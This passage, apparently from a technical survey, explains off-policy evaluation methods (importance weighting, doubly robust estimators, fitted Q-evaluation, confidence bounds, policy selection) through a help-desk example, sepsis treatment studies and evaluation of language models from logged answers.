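For "always B", $\beta^*$ and $V$ are both 0.8, so self-normalising is as precise as using the best constant. For "A and B equally often", $V$ is 0.65 and $\beta^*$ is about 0.84. The standard errors are 0.041 for IPS, 0.023 for the self-normalised form and 0.022 for the best constant. The self-normalised form would need about 13% more data to match the best constant's standard error.

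The analyst has to estimate $\beta^*$ from the log, which introduces a small bias of the same order as self-normalising does. Estimating $\beta^*$ on one part of the log and applying it to another removes this bias. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small logs. They expect the gain to be largest when the two policies differ a lot.

### Predicting the missing rewards

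The *direct method* does without weights. The analyst fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ to the logged rewards, asks it what each customer's outcome would be under the target policy, and averages the answers:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

The direct method needs no propensities, and no single line can dominate the result. But the model must be accurate for the actions that the target policy takes. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically fit the model without considering the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that don't matter to that policy's value. Nine-tenths of the help desk's lines are about A. A model that pulls its predictions for rare replies towards the overall success rate of 53% might predict 0.6 for B, and the direct method's estimate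 would then be 0.6.

If the model has the wrong form, a larger log does not remove its bias. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write that it is generally impossible to estimate how far a class of models is from the truth, so the analyst can't easily measure the bias.

### Two chances to be right

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

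$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \hat w_i\left(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The propensity $\hat\pi_0$ used in the weight $\hat w_i$ may be an estimate. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for B. The log contains 80 successes, each 0.4 above the prediction, and 20 failures, each 0.6 below it. The weighted correction is $10 \times (80 \times 0.4 - 20 \times 0.6)/1{,}000 = 0.2$, which brings the estimate back to 0.8.

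The name refers to the fact that only one of the two parts has to be right. For a single customer, the expected value of the bracket is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\left[\hat q(x,a) + \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)}\left(q(x,a) - \hat q(x,a)\right)\right]$$

Subtracting the true value $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)$ leaves the bias:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)}\right)\left(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\right)$$

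The first bracket is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. Suppose business rules overrode some of the desk's choices, so that the log gives B's propensity as 0.2 when it was really 0.1. The estimates for "always B" are then:

| Recorded propensity | Model's prediction for B | IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
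|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (right) | 0.8 (right) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 (right) | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.8 (right) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A good model also makes the estimate less noisy. Dudík and colleagues split the variance into parts, two of which matter for "always B" with correct propensities. The first comes from chance in the outcomes, since B sometimes fails, and no model can remove it. It contributes 1.6 before dividing by the 1,000 lines. The second comes from the lottery and equals $9 \times 0.8^2 = 5.76$ for IPS, because IPS weights the whole reward. The doubly robust form weights only the model's error, so even with the poor prediction of 0.6 this part is $9 \times 0.2^2 = 0.36$. The standard error drops from 0.086 to 0.044, close to the 0.04 that a perfect model would give.

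The proof assumes that the model is fixed before the analyst looks at the lines being averaged. If she fits it to those same lines, it will also fit some of their random noise. The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*: she fits the model on one part of the log, evaluates on another, and then swaps the two parts. Jiang and Li point out that the target policy must also be independent of the lines used to evaluate it, which is easy to forget when the policy was learned from the same log.

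*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* notes that when no logged action matches the target policy's, every weight is zero and the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction, with no correction from the logged rewards. In a short log, this can happen by chance even with full support.

### Clipping the largest weights

Suppose the desk normally sends B with probability 0.1, but with probability only 0.001 to the 2% of customers who write in a second language. Each line that records B being sent to one of these customers has a weight of 1,000. About one log in fifty contains such a line, and if the reply worked, the line adds $1{,}000/1{,}000 = 1$ to the estimate. The estimated success rate is then around 1.8, which is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1. These rare lines raise the standard error of IPS from 0.086 to 0.152.

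*Clipping* replaces any weight above a limit $M$ with $M$. In expectation, an action with weight $w > M$ then counts for only a fraction $M/w$ of its proper share:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clipped IPS}] - V = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\max\left(0,\,1 - \frac{M}{w}\right) r\right]$$

With a limit of 10, the standard error falls to 0.085. The estimate then gives almost no weight to second-language customers, which makes it about 1.6 percentage points too low if B also solves 80% of their problems. That bias is worth accepting for the smaller standard error. A limit of 5 would reduce the standard error further, to 0.043, but it would be a very bad choice because it would halve the weight of every B line in the log and bring the estimate down to 0.4.

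The clipping limit is hard to choose because the bias depends on rewards in the part of the log with the fewest lines. Clipping biases a doubly robust estimate less, because it pulls the estimate toward the model's prediction instead of toward zero. With a limit of 5 and a model prediction of 0.6, the doubly robust estimate is 0.7.

Analysts who have to estimate the propensities often set a minimum value for them, which also limits how large the weights can get. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment and raises very small probabilities to 0.0001, which still allows a weight of about 10,000 for a single decision. Its main analysis also truncates the importance ratios, and it repeats the calculation without truncation to see how much truncation changes the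 result.

### Combining logs from several policies

Companies change their systems, so a log often contains data from more than one behaviour policy. Suppose the help desk served another 1,000 customers with a lottery that sent B half the time. Each new B line has a weight of 2, compared with 10 for the old ones. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) compares three existing ways to combine such logs. Naive IPS gives each line the weight from its own log. Balanced IPS divides by the average propensity across the logs, here 0.3, so all B lines count equally. Weighted IPS computes a separate estimate from each log and gives the noisier one less influence. Earlier work had found that whether balanced or weighted IPS is better depends on the problem.

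Huh and Seo search over a broad family of unbiased estimators that contains all three and derive the one with the smallest variance. It adds a correction to balanced IPS:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\bar\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i + \sum_k \alpha_k - \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\,\pi_k(a_i \mid x_i)}{\bar\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th behaviour policy and $\bar\pi_0$ is the average of these policies, weighted by the size of each log. The correction has an expected value of zero, so it changes only the variance of the estimate. The analyst finds the constants $\alpha_k$, one for each behaviour policy, by solving a small system of linear equations whose coefficients she estimates from the logs. She doesn't need a model of the rewards.

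For "always B" with the help desk's two logs, the standard errors for large samples work out as follows:

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Naive IPS | 0.046 |
| Balanced IPS | 0.030 |
| Weighted IPS | 0.029 |
| Huh and Seo's estimator | 0.016 |

The last figure is what 600 direct trials of B would give, which is about the number of times B was used in the two logs. Huh and Seo tested the new estimator on four classification datasets turned into logged decisions. It had a lower error than the three older estimators in all 276 comparisons with known propensities and in 262 of 276 with estimated ones. Their guarantee of the smallest variance applies to large logs of single decisions, rather than sequences, with known propensities. With only one behaviour policy, the correction vanishes and the formula is ordinary IPS, so Jeunen and Gupta's constant is still useful in that case.

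### Why long episodes are harder

When an episode has many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state and the behaviour policy takes that action half the time. A 20-step episode matches the target policy throughout with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million, and a matching episode gets a weight of about a million. A log of 1,000 episodes almost certainly contains no match, so the IPS estimate is zero. If one episode did match, the estimate would be about a thousand times that episode's reward. The estimator is still unbiased because its errors average out over many logs, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. Self-normalising doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives zero divided by zero if no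 episode matches and just that episode's reward if one does. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this exponential growth of the variance with episode length the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

If rewards arrive during an episode, the analyst can improve the estimate by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot have affected it. About one episode in eight matches for the first three steps, so early rewards are easy to estimate, but the reward at step 20 is as hard to estimate as before. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses this step-wise version to evaluate policies over whole user sessions.

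Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by applying it at every step, starting from the end of the episode:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma\,\hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The ratio at step $t$ is $\rho_t$. The fitted *Q-function* $\hat Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the target policy, and $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right. A good $\hat Q$ removes the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not the noise in the rewards or state transitions. In the 20-step example, even with a perfect $\hat Q$, the estimate's variance still includes the variance of the noise in the final reward, multiplied by about a million.

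### Avoiding the product of weights

*Fitted Q-evaluation* extends the direct method to long tasks. It starts with $\hat Q_0 = 0$ and repeatedly fits a new function to the logged steps:

$$\hat Q_k = \arg\min_{Q}\sum_{i,t}\left(Q(s_t^i,a_t^i) - r_t^i - \gamma\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s_{t+1}^i)\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1}^i,a)\right)^2$$

The first round fits the function to predict the immediate reward. The second adds the reward expected one step later if the target policy chooses the next action. After 20 rounds, the function predicts the reward over a 20-step episode. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction at the starting states.

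A Q-function can learn from episodes that match the target policy at only some steps. In the example above, the 1,000 episodes contain 20,000 steps, and about half of those steps use the target policy's action. An episode that matches only at steps 7 to 9 still helps to predict what happens there, whereas the product weight discards the whole episode. The sepsis study fits a separate Q-function for each treatment policy it evaluates, averaging the predictions of three models trained from different random starting points.

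This efficiency depends on three assumptions. The recorded state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so that the analyst can join steps from different patients or conversations. The log must cover the states and actions that the target policy would reach. The class of functions must be able to represent the true values at every round of fitting, because an error in one round enters the targets of the next. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that such methods did worse when the functions were too simple or so flexible that they overfitted, though neither problem affects IPS.

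Liu and colleagues keep the weights but apply them to single steps instead of whole episodes. If $d^{\pi}(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, the average reward per step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\cdot r(s,a)\right]$$

The first fraction is the *state-visitation ratio*. Liu and colleagues give an example with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the target policy moves anticlockwise just as often. By symmetry, both visit every state equally, so the visitation ratio is 1 everywhere and the weight is just the ratio for the current action. If each policy moves in its preferred direction 90% of the time, the average squared weight is about 8. Multiplying the action ratios over 20 steps instead would give an average squared weight of more than $10^{18}$.

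In most problems, the analyst has to learn the ratio $w(s) = d^{\pi}(s)/d^{\pi_0}(s)$. She can use the fact that, after correct weighting, the flow into each state must equal the weight of that state. Liu and colleagues search for the function $w$ with the smallest detectable imbalance:

$$\min_w \max_f \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - w(s')\right)f(s')\right]\right)^2$$

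This version of the condition is for tasks without discounting. Here $s'$ is the next state, the average is taken over the log, and $w$ must average 1 because otherwise $w = 0$ everywhere would satisfy the condition. The test function $f$ detects states where the flows don't balance. The method needs a complete record of the state, a log that covers every relevant state, a function class for $w$ that contains the correct ratio, and a function class for $f$ rich enough to detect incorrect ones. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the visitation ratio with a fitted value function, so the estimate is accurate if either one is accurate.

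Recent theory describes how well such methods can work when the Q-function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) bounds the error of a standard linear method by about

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\hat C$ measures coverage through the features. There is no product over steps, and the analyst can compute $\hat C$ from the log. She cannot compute whether the features are adequate.

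### Confidence bounds

An estimate of 0.8 for "always B" is more useful if the manager also knows how low the true value might be, because the desk currently solves 53% of problems and she wants to be sure the change is an improvement. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for computing a lower bound on a policy's value in sequential tasks, using only episodes from other policies.

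The simplest bound with a guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range $b$ of the weighted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. For "always B", the range is 10, so the 95% margin is 0.43. Dudík and colleagues prove a bound that also uses the variance. It applies to the doubly robust estimator, but the model can be as crude as a constant prediction of 0.5 for every reply. The alternative is to assume that the error follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for a large log with moderate weights.

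| Method | 95% interval for "always B" | Guaranteed for this log size? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, IPS | 37% to 100% | Yes |
| Dudík and colleagues, constant prediction of 0.5 | 60% to 100% | Yes |
| Normal approximation, IPS | 63% to 97% | No |
| Normal approximation, self-normalised | 72% to 88% | No |

The first interval includes 53%, so it would not justify the change, but the other three would. Practitioners usually choose the approximations. Jiang and Li find strict intervals too pessimistic in practice, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier results in which approximate bounds from resampling the log needed about a tenth as much data.

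Approximations are least reliable when the weights are extreme. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains that the analyst must estimate the variance from the same weighted data as the mean. In the example with second-language customers, 98% of logs contain no line with a weight of 1,000, and those logs give a standard error of about 0.085 instead of the true 0.152. The problem is worse with 20-step episodes, because a log with no matching episode gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero.

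Several methods aim for tighter bounds without relying on the normal approximation. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) builds a lower bound around the self-normalised estimate and accounts for its bias. For long tasks, *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids importance weights. It finds the set of Q-functions compatible with the log at a chosen confidence level, then reports the highest and lowest policy values in that set. This interval is valid only if the true Q-function belongs to the function class the analyst chose.

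The manager can also invalidate an interval by checking the results too often. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) stresses that an ordinary 95% interval applies to a log whose size was fixed in advance. If she checks every evening and closes the log on the first day that B looks significantly better, the chance of a false alarm exceeds 5%. *Confidence sequences* are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, so she may stop whenever she likes. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs them for single decisions and finds them not much wider than ordinary intervals.

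All these intervals measure the error from a limited sample and leave out errors that a larger sample would not reduce. If staff had saved B for the easy problems, as in the earlier example, "always B" would solve 53% of problems, and three of the four intervals in the table would exclude that figure. Wrong propensities can also make an interval miss the true value. An interval describes the customers in the log, who may differ from next year's.

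Finally, the calculation assumes that a customer's outcome depends only on the reply that customer received. Douglas and colleagues note that this assumption can fail on social platforms, where users affect one another. It could also fail at the help desk. If reply B invites the customer to phone a specialist, it may work well when one customer in ten receives it, but the specialists may not be able to answer ten times as many calls when every customer does.

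## How accurate logged estimates are when they are used to choose a policy

The confidence intervals above apply to one policy that somebody picked before looking at the results. Usually, though, people estimate the value of many candidate policies from the same log and deploy the one with the highest estimate. That policy may not be the best, since its estimate could be the highest because of chance error.

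### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the help desk has 20 candidate policies, each of which would solve exactly 60% of problems. The log gives an unbiased estimate for each, with a standard error of 5 percentage points and independent errors. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 69%, so a manager who picks the policy with that estimate can expect it to solve about 60% of problems, nine points below the estimate. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

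It can also lead her to the wrong policy. Suppose she adds a 21st candidate that solves 65% of problems and that the log covers well, so its estimate has a standard error of only 1 point. This is clearly the best policy, but it has the highest estimate only about 5% of the time, about as often as she would pick it at random. Chance error nearly always pushes at least one of the other 20 estimates above it.

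If she re-estimates the chosen policy on a part of the log that she did not use for choosing, the estimate is no longer exaggerated, but she may still have the wrong policy. Ranking the candidates by a lower confidence bound helps more. With one-sided 95% bounds, she would pick the best policy about 80% of the time.

Importance weighting can favour well-covered policies even without such a bound. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests estimators on choosing whom to treat under a fixed budget. Inverse propensity scoring picked the easiest candidate to evaluate about 1.8 times as often as that candidate was the best, and up to 2.8 times as often on a more competitive set of candidates. A plausible reason is that, as with the second-language customers, large weights usually make a poorly covered policy's estimate too low and occasionally make it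 far too high, so the policy usually loses the comparison.

### Getting the value right and getting the order right

To choose a policy, the manager only needs to rank the candidates correctly. The table shows two made-up estimators applied to four policies, with values given as the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy | True value | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
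| 2 | 55 | 75 | 58 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| 4 | 65 | 85 | 56 |

The first estimator is wrong by 20 points every time, compared with an average error of about 6 points for the second, but choosing a policy with the first gives the best one and choosing with the second gives the worst.

*Rank correlation* measures how well an estimator orders the candidates. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s true rank and its estimated rank, and there are $N$ policies without ties, Spearman's version is

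$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect order, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. *Regret@k* measures how much value the manager loses if she can choose only among the $k$ policies with the highest estimates:

$$\text{Regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i - \max_{j \in \text{top } k} V_j$$

The second estimator has a regret@1 of 15 points. If she could try its top two policies on customers and keep the better one, the loss would be 10 points.

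### Tests in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can find a policy's true value by running it, then compare that value with the estimate from a log. In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues made this comparison for 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. No method was consistently the most accurate. The most reliable method, a hybrid of importance weights and fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best method in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in about 24%, and the best pure weighting method in about 5%.

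The study found that differences between the policies harmed the estimates more than long tasks did, although many people in the field had thought that long tasks were the main cause of poor estimates. Starting from a short task with similar policies, a longer task made the estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them a hundred times less accurate. The study treated the two changes as comparable when the largest single-step weight, raised to the power of the number of steps, was the same for both. For example, a weight of 2 over ten steps and a weight of 4 over five steps both give 1,024.

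Every method still did worse on long tasks. In Enduro, which ran for 1,000 steps, none of the methods based on fitted values convincingly beat the average reward in the log, an estimate that assumes the new policy is worth the same as the old one.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tests how well methods rank and select policies, as well as how accurate their estimates are. Most tasks in its benchmark, DOPE, involve simulated robots, and each task has between 10 and 96 candidate policies. DOPE withholds the propensities, so methods that need them have to estimate them from the log.

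DOPE has two parts. In the first, the logs contain a wide range of successes and failures, and the candidates are policies trained on those same logs. In the second, the logs come from varied and often narrower sources, such as human demonstrations, and most of the candidates learned separately by trial and error. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first part and 0.25 in the second. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.69 means ranking about 75% of pairs of candidates correctly, and 0.25 means about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company considering a big change to its system is closer to the second case.

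The best method also depended on the measure. In the second part, fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest error and the lowest regret@1, but importance sampling ranked the policies better overall. Fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies on some tasks where it did badly, which is the worst kind of error when the top-ranked policy is about to be deployed. Learned simulators, which predict the next state and reward, instead failed by giving all the policies similar values.

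Learned simulators were among the best methods in the first part of DOPE, although they had been among the worst in the 2019 comparison. Fu and colleagues found that details of the neural network could change the results considerably. Newer methods have improved on these scores. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) names a learned simulator from 2024 as the state of the art on DOPE.

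### Choosing training settings without a trial

Many candidate policies are snapshots of the same program, saved during offline training. Somebody has to choose the snapshot, the algorithm and the settings. Fu and colleagues plotted the true performance of such snapshots and found that the algorithms behaved very differently from task to task, so no fixed rule about when to stop training would have worked on every task.

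*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested whether the log can be used to choose a policy. Estimating each finished policy's value separately worked better than the simplest approach, which is to use the value that the learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. For two algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged actions, the separate estimates had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the policies' actual values on most tasks, and the regret was often close to zero. For D4PG, which lacks that constraint, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks, which involved simulated bodies learning to move.

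So the log can be a good guide to training settings when the candidates stay close to it. But the estimator has its own settings, such as the size of its neural network. Voloshin and colleagues write in the 2021 version of their study that tuning these settings is impractical because there is no trial score to tune them against.

### Shortlists and A/B tests

Companies that can run trials often use the log to shorten the list of candidate policies, then compare the remaining ones in an A/B test. Regret@k doesn't measure what happens to customers who get the bad policies on the shortlist. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two estimators with the same squared error, the same rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret@1 of zero. One underestimates some good policies, while the other overestimates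 some bad ones, so the second estimator's top three policies would do more harm during the trial.

Their alternative borrows a measure from finance:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best@}k - J(\pi_0)}{\text{std@}k}$$

The ratio divides the improvement of the best shortlisted policy over the behaviour policy by the spread of true values on the shortlist. On six of seven control tasks, the best estimator by this ratio differed from the best by regret in at least nine of ten runs. But in one of the paper's examples, where the existing policy is already very good, a random shortlist scores higher on the ratio than one from a cautious estimator. A manager with a good system to protect might reasonably prefer the cautious estimator's shortlist.

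An A/B test can also pick the worse policy, sometimes more often than an estimate from the log does. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, showed this in simulated tests. They used KuaiRec, a dataset that records how much each of 1,411 people watched of each of 3,327 videos. It has no missing entries, so they could calculate the true value of any recommendation policy. They compared two fairly similar policies, A and B, 10,000 times. Averaging the rewards in each group of the A/B test picked the worse policy in 27.49% of the trials, while reweighting the data from policy A alone did so in 9.05%.

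The reason is that choosing depends on the error in the *difference* between two estimates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_A - \hat V_B) = \text{Var}(\hat V_A) + \text{Var}(\hat V_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat V_A, \hat V_B)$$

In an A/B test, the two groups contain different people, so the covariance between their estimates is zero. When both estimates come from one log, a chance excess of easy customers raises both, and much of that error cancels in the difference between them.

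The help desk shows when this is useful. It currently sends B to 10% of customers. Suppose the manager compares that with sending B to 20%, or with always sending B. She can run an A/B test with 1,000 customers in each group or reweight 1,000 logged lines. A normal approximation gives these figures:

| Proposed share of B | True gain | Standard error, A/B test | Standard error, log | Wrong choice, A/B test | Wrong choice, log |
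|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 points | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 27 points | 2.0 | 8.3 | almost never | 0.06% |

Choosing with the log is far more reliable than choosing with the other method when the change is small. When the change is large, both methods almost always lead to the correct choice, but the log's estimate of the gain is four times as noisy. Reweighting works best when the policies are similar, and in KuaiRec, too, its advantage could disappear when they differed a lot.

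The log must also cover the new policy's actions, record the correct propensities and have no hidden confounding. The KuaiRec simulation met all these conditions by design. A real A/B test doesn't depend on any of them, because people are assigned at random and both policies are measured directly.

Konishi and colleagues conclude that companies should analyse A/B tests better, not that they should stop running them. Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities that policies A and B give to the action a customer received. Their method multiplies each reward by

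$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

and adds up the averages from the two groups to estimate policy A's advantage. An action that both policies choose equally often gets a weight of zero, since it can't contribute to the difference between them. No weight can exceed 1 in size. In the help desk's comparison of 10% with 20%, this would cut the standard error of the A/B test from 2.2 points to about 0.5. On KuaiRec, with less similar policies, the method needed 100 to 200 samples to bring the error rate down to 5%, while ordinary averages needed 350 to 400.

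Off-policy estimates can also be unreliable when the log measures something other than what the company wants. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) compared systems that recommend playlists or lists of news articles. They found the estimates reliable only when the reward of interest matched the logged behaviour. A log of clicks, for instance, may be a poor guide for a service that also cares about variety. Their alternative asks language models which of two lists a given user would prefer, and its rankings were more stable when the researchers changed how much each goal counted. However, they checked those preferences against scores computed from old data, not a live test, and they recommend the method only for deciding what to test live.

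### Sepsis: choosing a treatment policy from hospital records

Hospitals can't try hundreds of treatment policies on patients to choose one. The best-known attempt to choose a policy from records is the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The researchers trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions.

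The researchers built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. If all 500 had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest plain estimate would have been about three standard errors too high. Using a lower bound penalises versions with noisy estimates, but a 95% bound for one policy doesn't hold with 95% confidence for the policy selected from 500. The researchers therefore also evaluated the chosen version on a separate database of about 79,000 admissions, where its estimated value was again higher than that of the doctors' decisions.

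A second database largely solves the problem of lucky errors, but not confounding. In both databases, doctors chose treatments partly based on signs of illness that the records may not contain, so both estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used sepsis to explain why such evaluations are fragile in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Few patients receive the treatment that a learned policy recommends at every step, so a weighted estimate may depend on a handful of them. They also warn about a popular kind of graph, in which mortality is lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Very sick patients tend to get large doses and are more likely to die. If a policy recommends small doses, the patients whose doses differed most from its recommendations will often be the sickest,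 and the graph will look favourable even if the policy is useless.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. An average value can't replace this kind of inspection, because it can look good even when some doses would be unacceptable to any doctor.

The newest evidence has not settled how accurate these estimates are. The 2026 vasopressin trial did not test the policy from the OVISS study, so its results can't be used to judge that study's projection. The 2026 study of language-model treatment policies repeated its calculation without truncated weights. This is a useful check on the decision to truncate, but both calculations use the same records, so any confounding in them would affect both.

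### Evaluating language models from logged answers

Suppose a developer wants to evaluate a new model using thousands of scored answers from an old one. The standard method multiplies each score by a weight, which is the new model's probability of the whole answer divided by the old model's. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios, one per token. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability only 5% lower than the old model did, the weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. The weights must still average 1 over many logs, so a few very rare answers have enormous weights.

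A doubly robust estimate doesn't avoid this, because it relies almost entirely on the reward model's predictions when the weights are close to zero, as Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE*. Developers who can use a model only through a company's interface may not be able to get the probabilities.

The weights are easier to handle when the possible answers form a short list. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies logs in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. It assumes that people's preferences depend on which answers they saw, not on the order in which the model listed them. The weight then depends only on the probability of the *set* of answers. If there were only seven possible answers and people ranked all of them, every weight would be 1, because all 5,040 possible orders contain the same set. This method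 suits a help desk with prepared replies better than a model that writes freely.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested open-ended answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The log contained answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model set up to give unhelpful answers. The study treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer, and the study calibrated those scores against a sample of GPT-5's. The calibration accounted for answer length because such judges often favour long answers.

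| Method | New answers from each policy? | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | No | 38% |
| Stabilised weights | No | 47% |
| Cheap judge, uncalibrated | Yes | 91% |
| Cheap judge, calibrated | Yes | 94% |
| Doubly robust, calibrated judge and stabilised weights | Yes | 94% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Unreliable computed probabilities were part of the problem. For the copy of the logging model, every weight should have been 1, making the effective sample size equal to the full log, but it was only 26% of the log. For the three policies that differed from the logging model, it was below 1%.

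Stabilising, which evens out the weights, raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy but left the ranking no better than chance. It couldn't add the missing kinds of answer to the log, where only 19% to 49% of answers were typical of what the three different policies would write. A high effective sample size after stabilising therefore doesn't guarantee coverage. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short answers, for choosing among tools, or for models that are almost identical to the old one.

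The 94% is less impressive than it looks because four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful model, which is easy to place last. The true scores also came from another language model, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking would match people's. The calibrated judge ranked the unhelpful model correctly but overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the judge's scores with GPT-5's on the unhelpful model's own answers revealed this error. The researchers recommend collecting 50 to 200 such labels for each new policy, which isn't possible when no new checks can be run.

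Xiang and colleagues used human preferences as the truth. They had labelled answers from older models and unlabelled answers from the model under evaluation, and they wanted to estimate how often people would prefer the latter to a rival's answer. Their method, OTROPE, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses weights $w_i$ for the labelled answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's answers as closely as possible. With $\hat g$ for the prediction of a panel of small language models and $g_i$ for the human label, the estimate is

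$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\text{new answer}_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(g_i - \hat g(\text{old answer}_i)\right)$$

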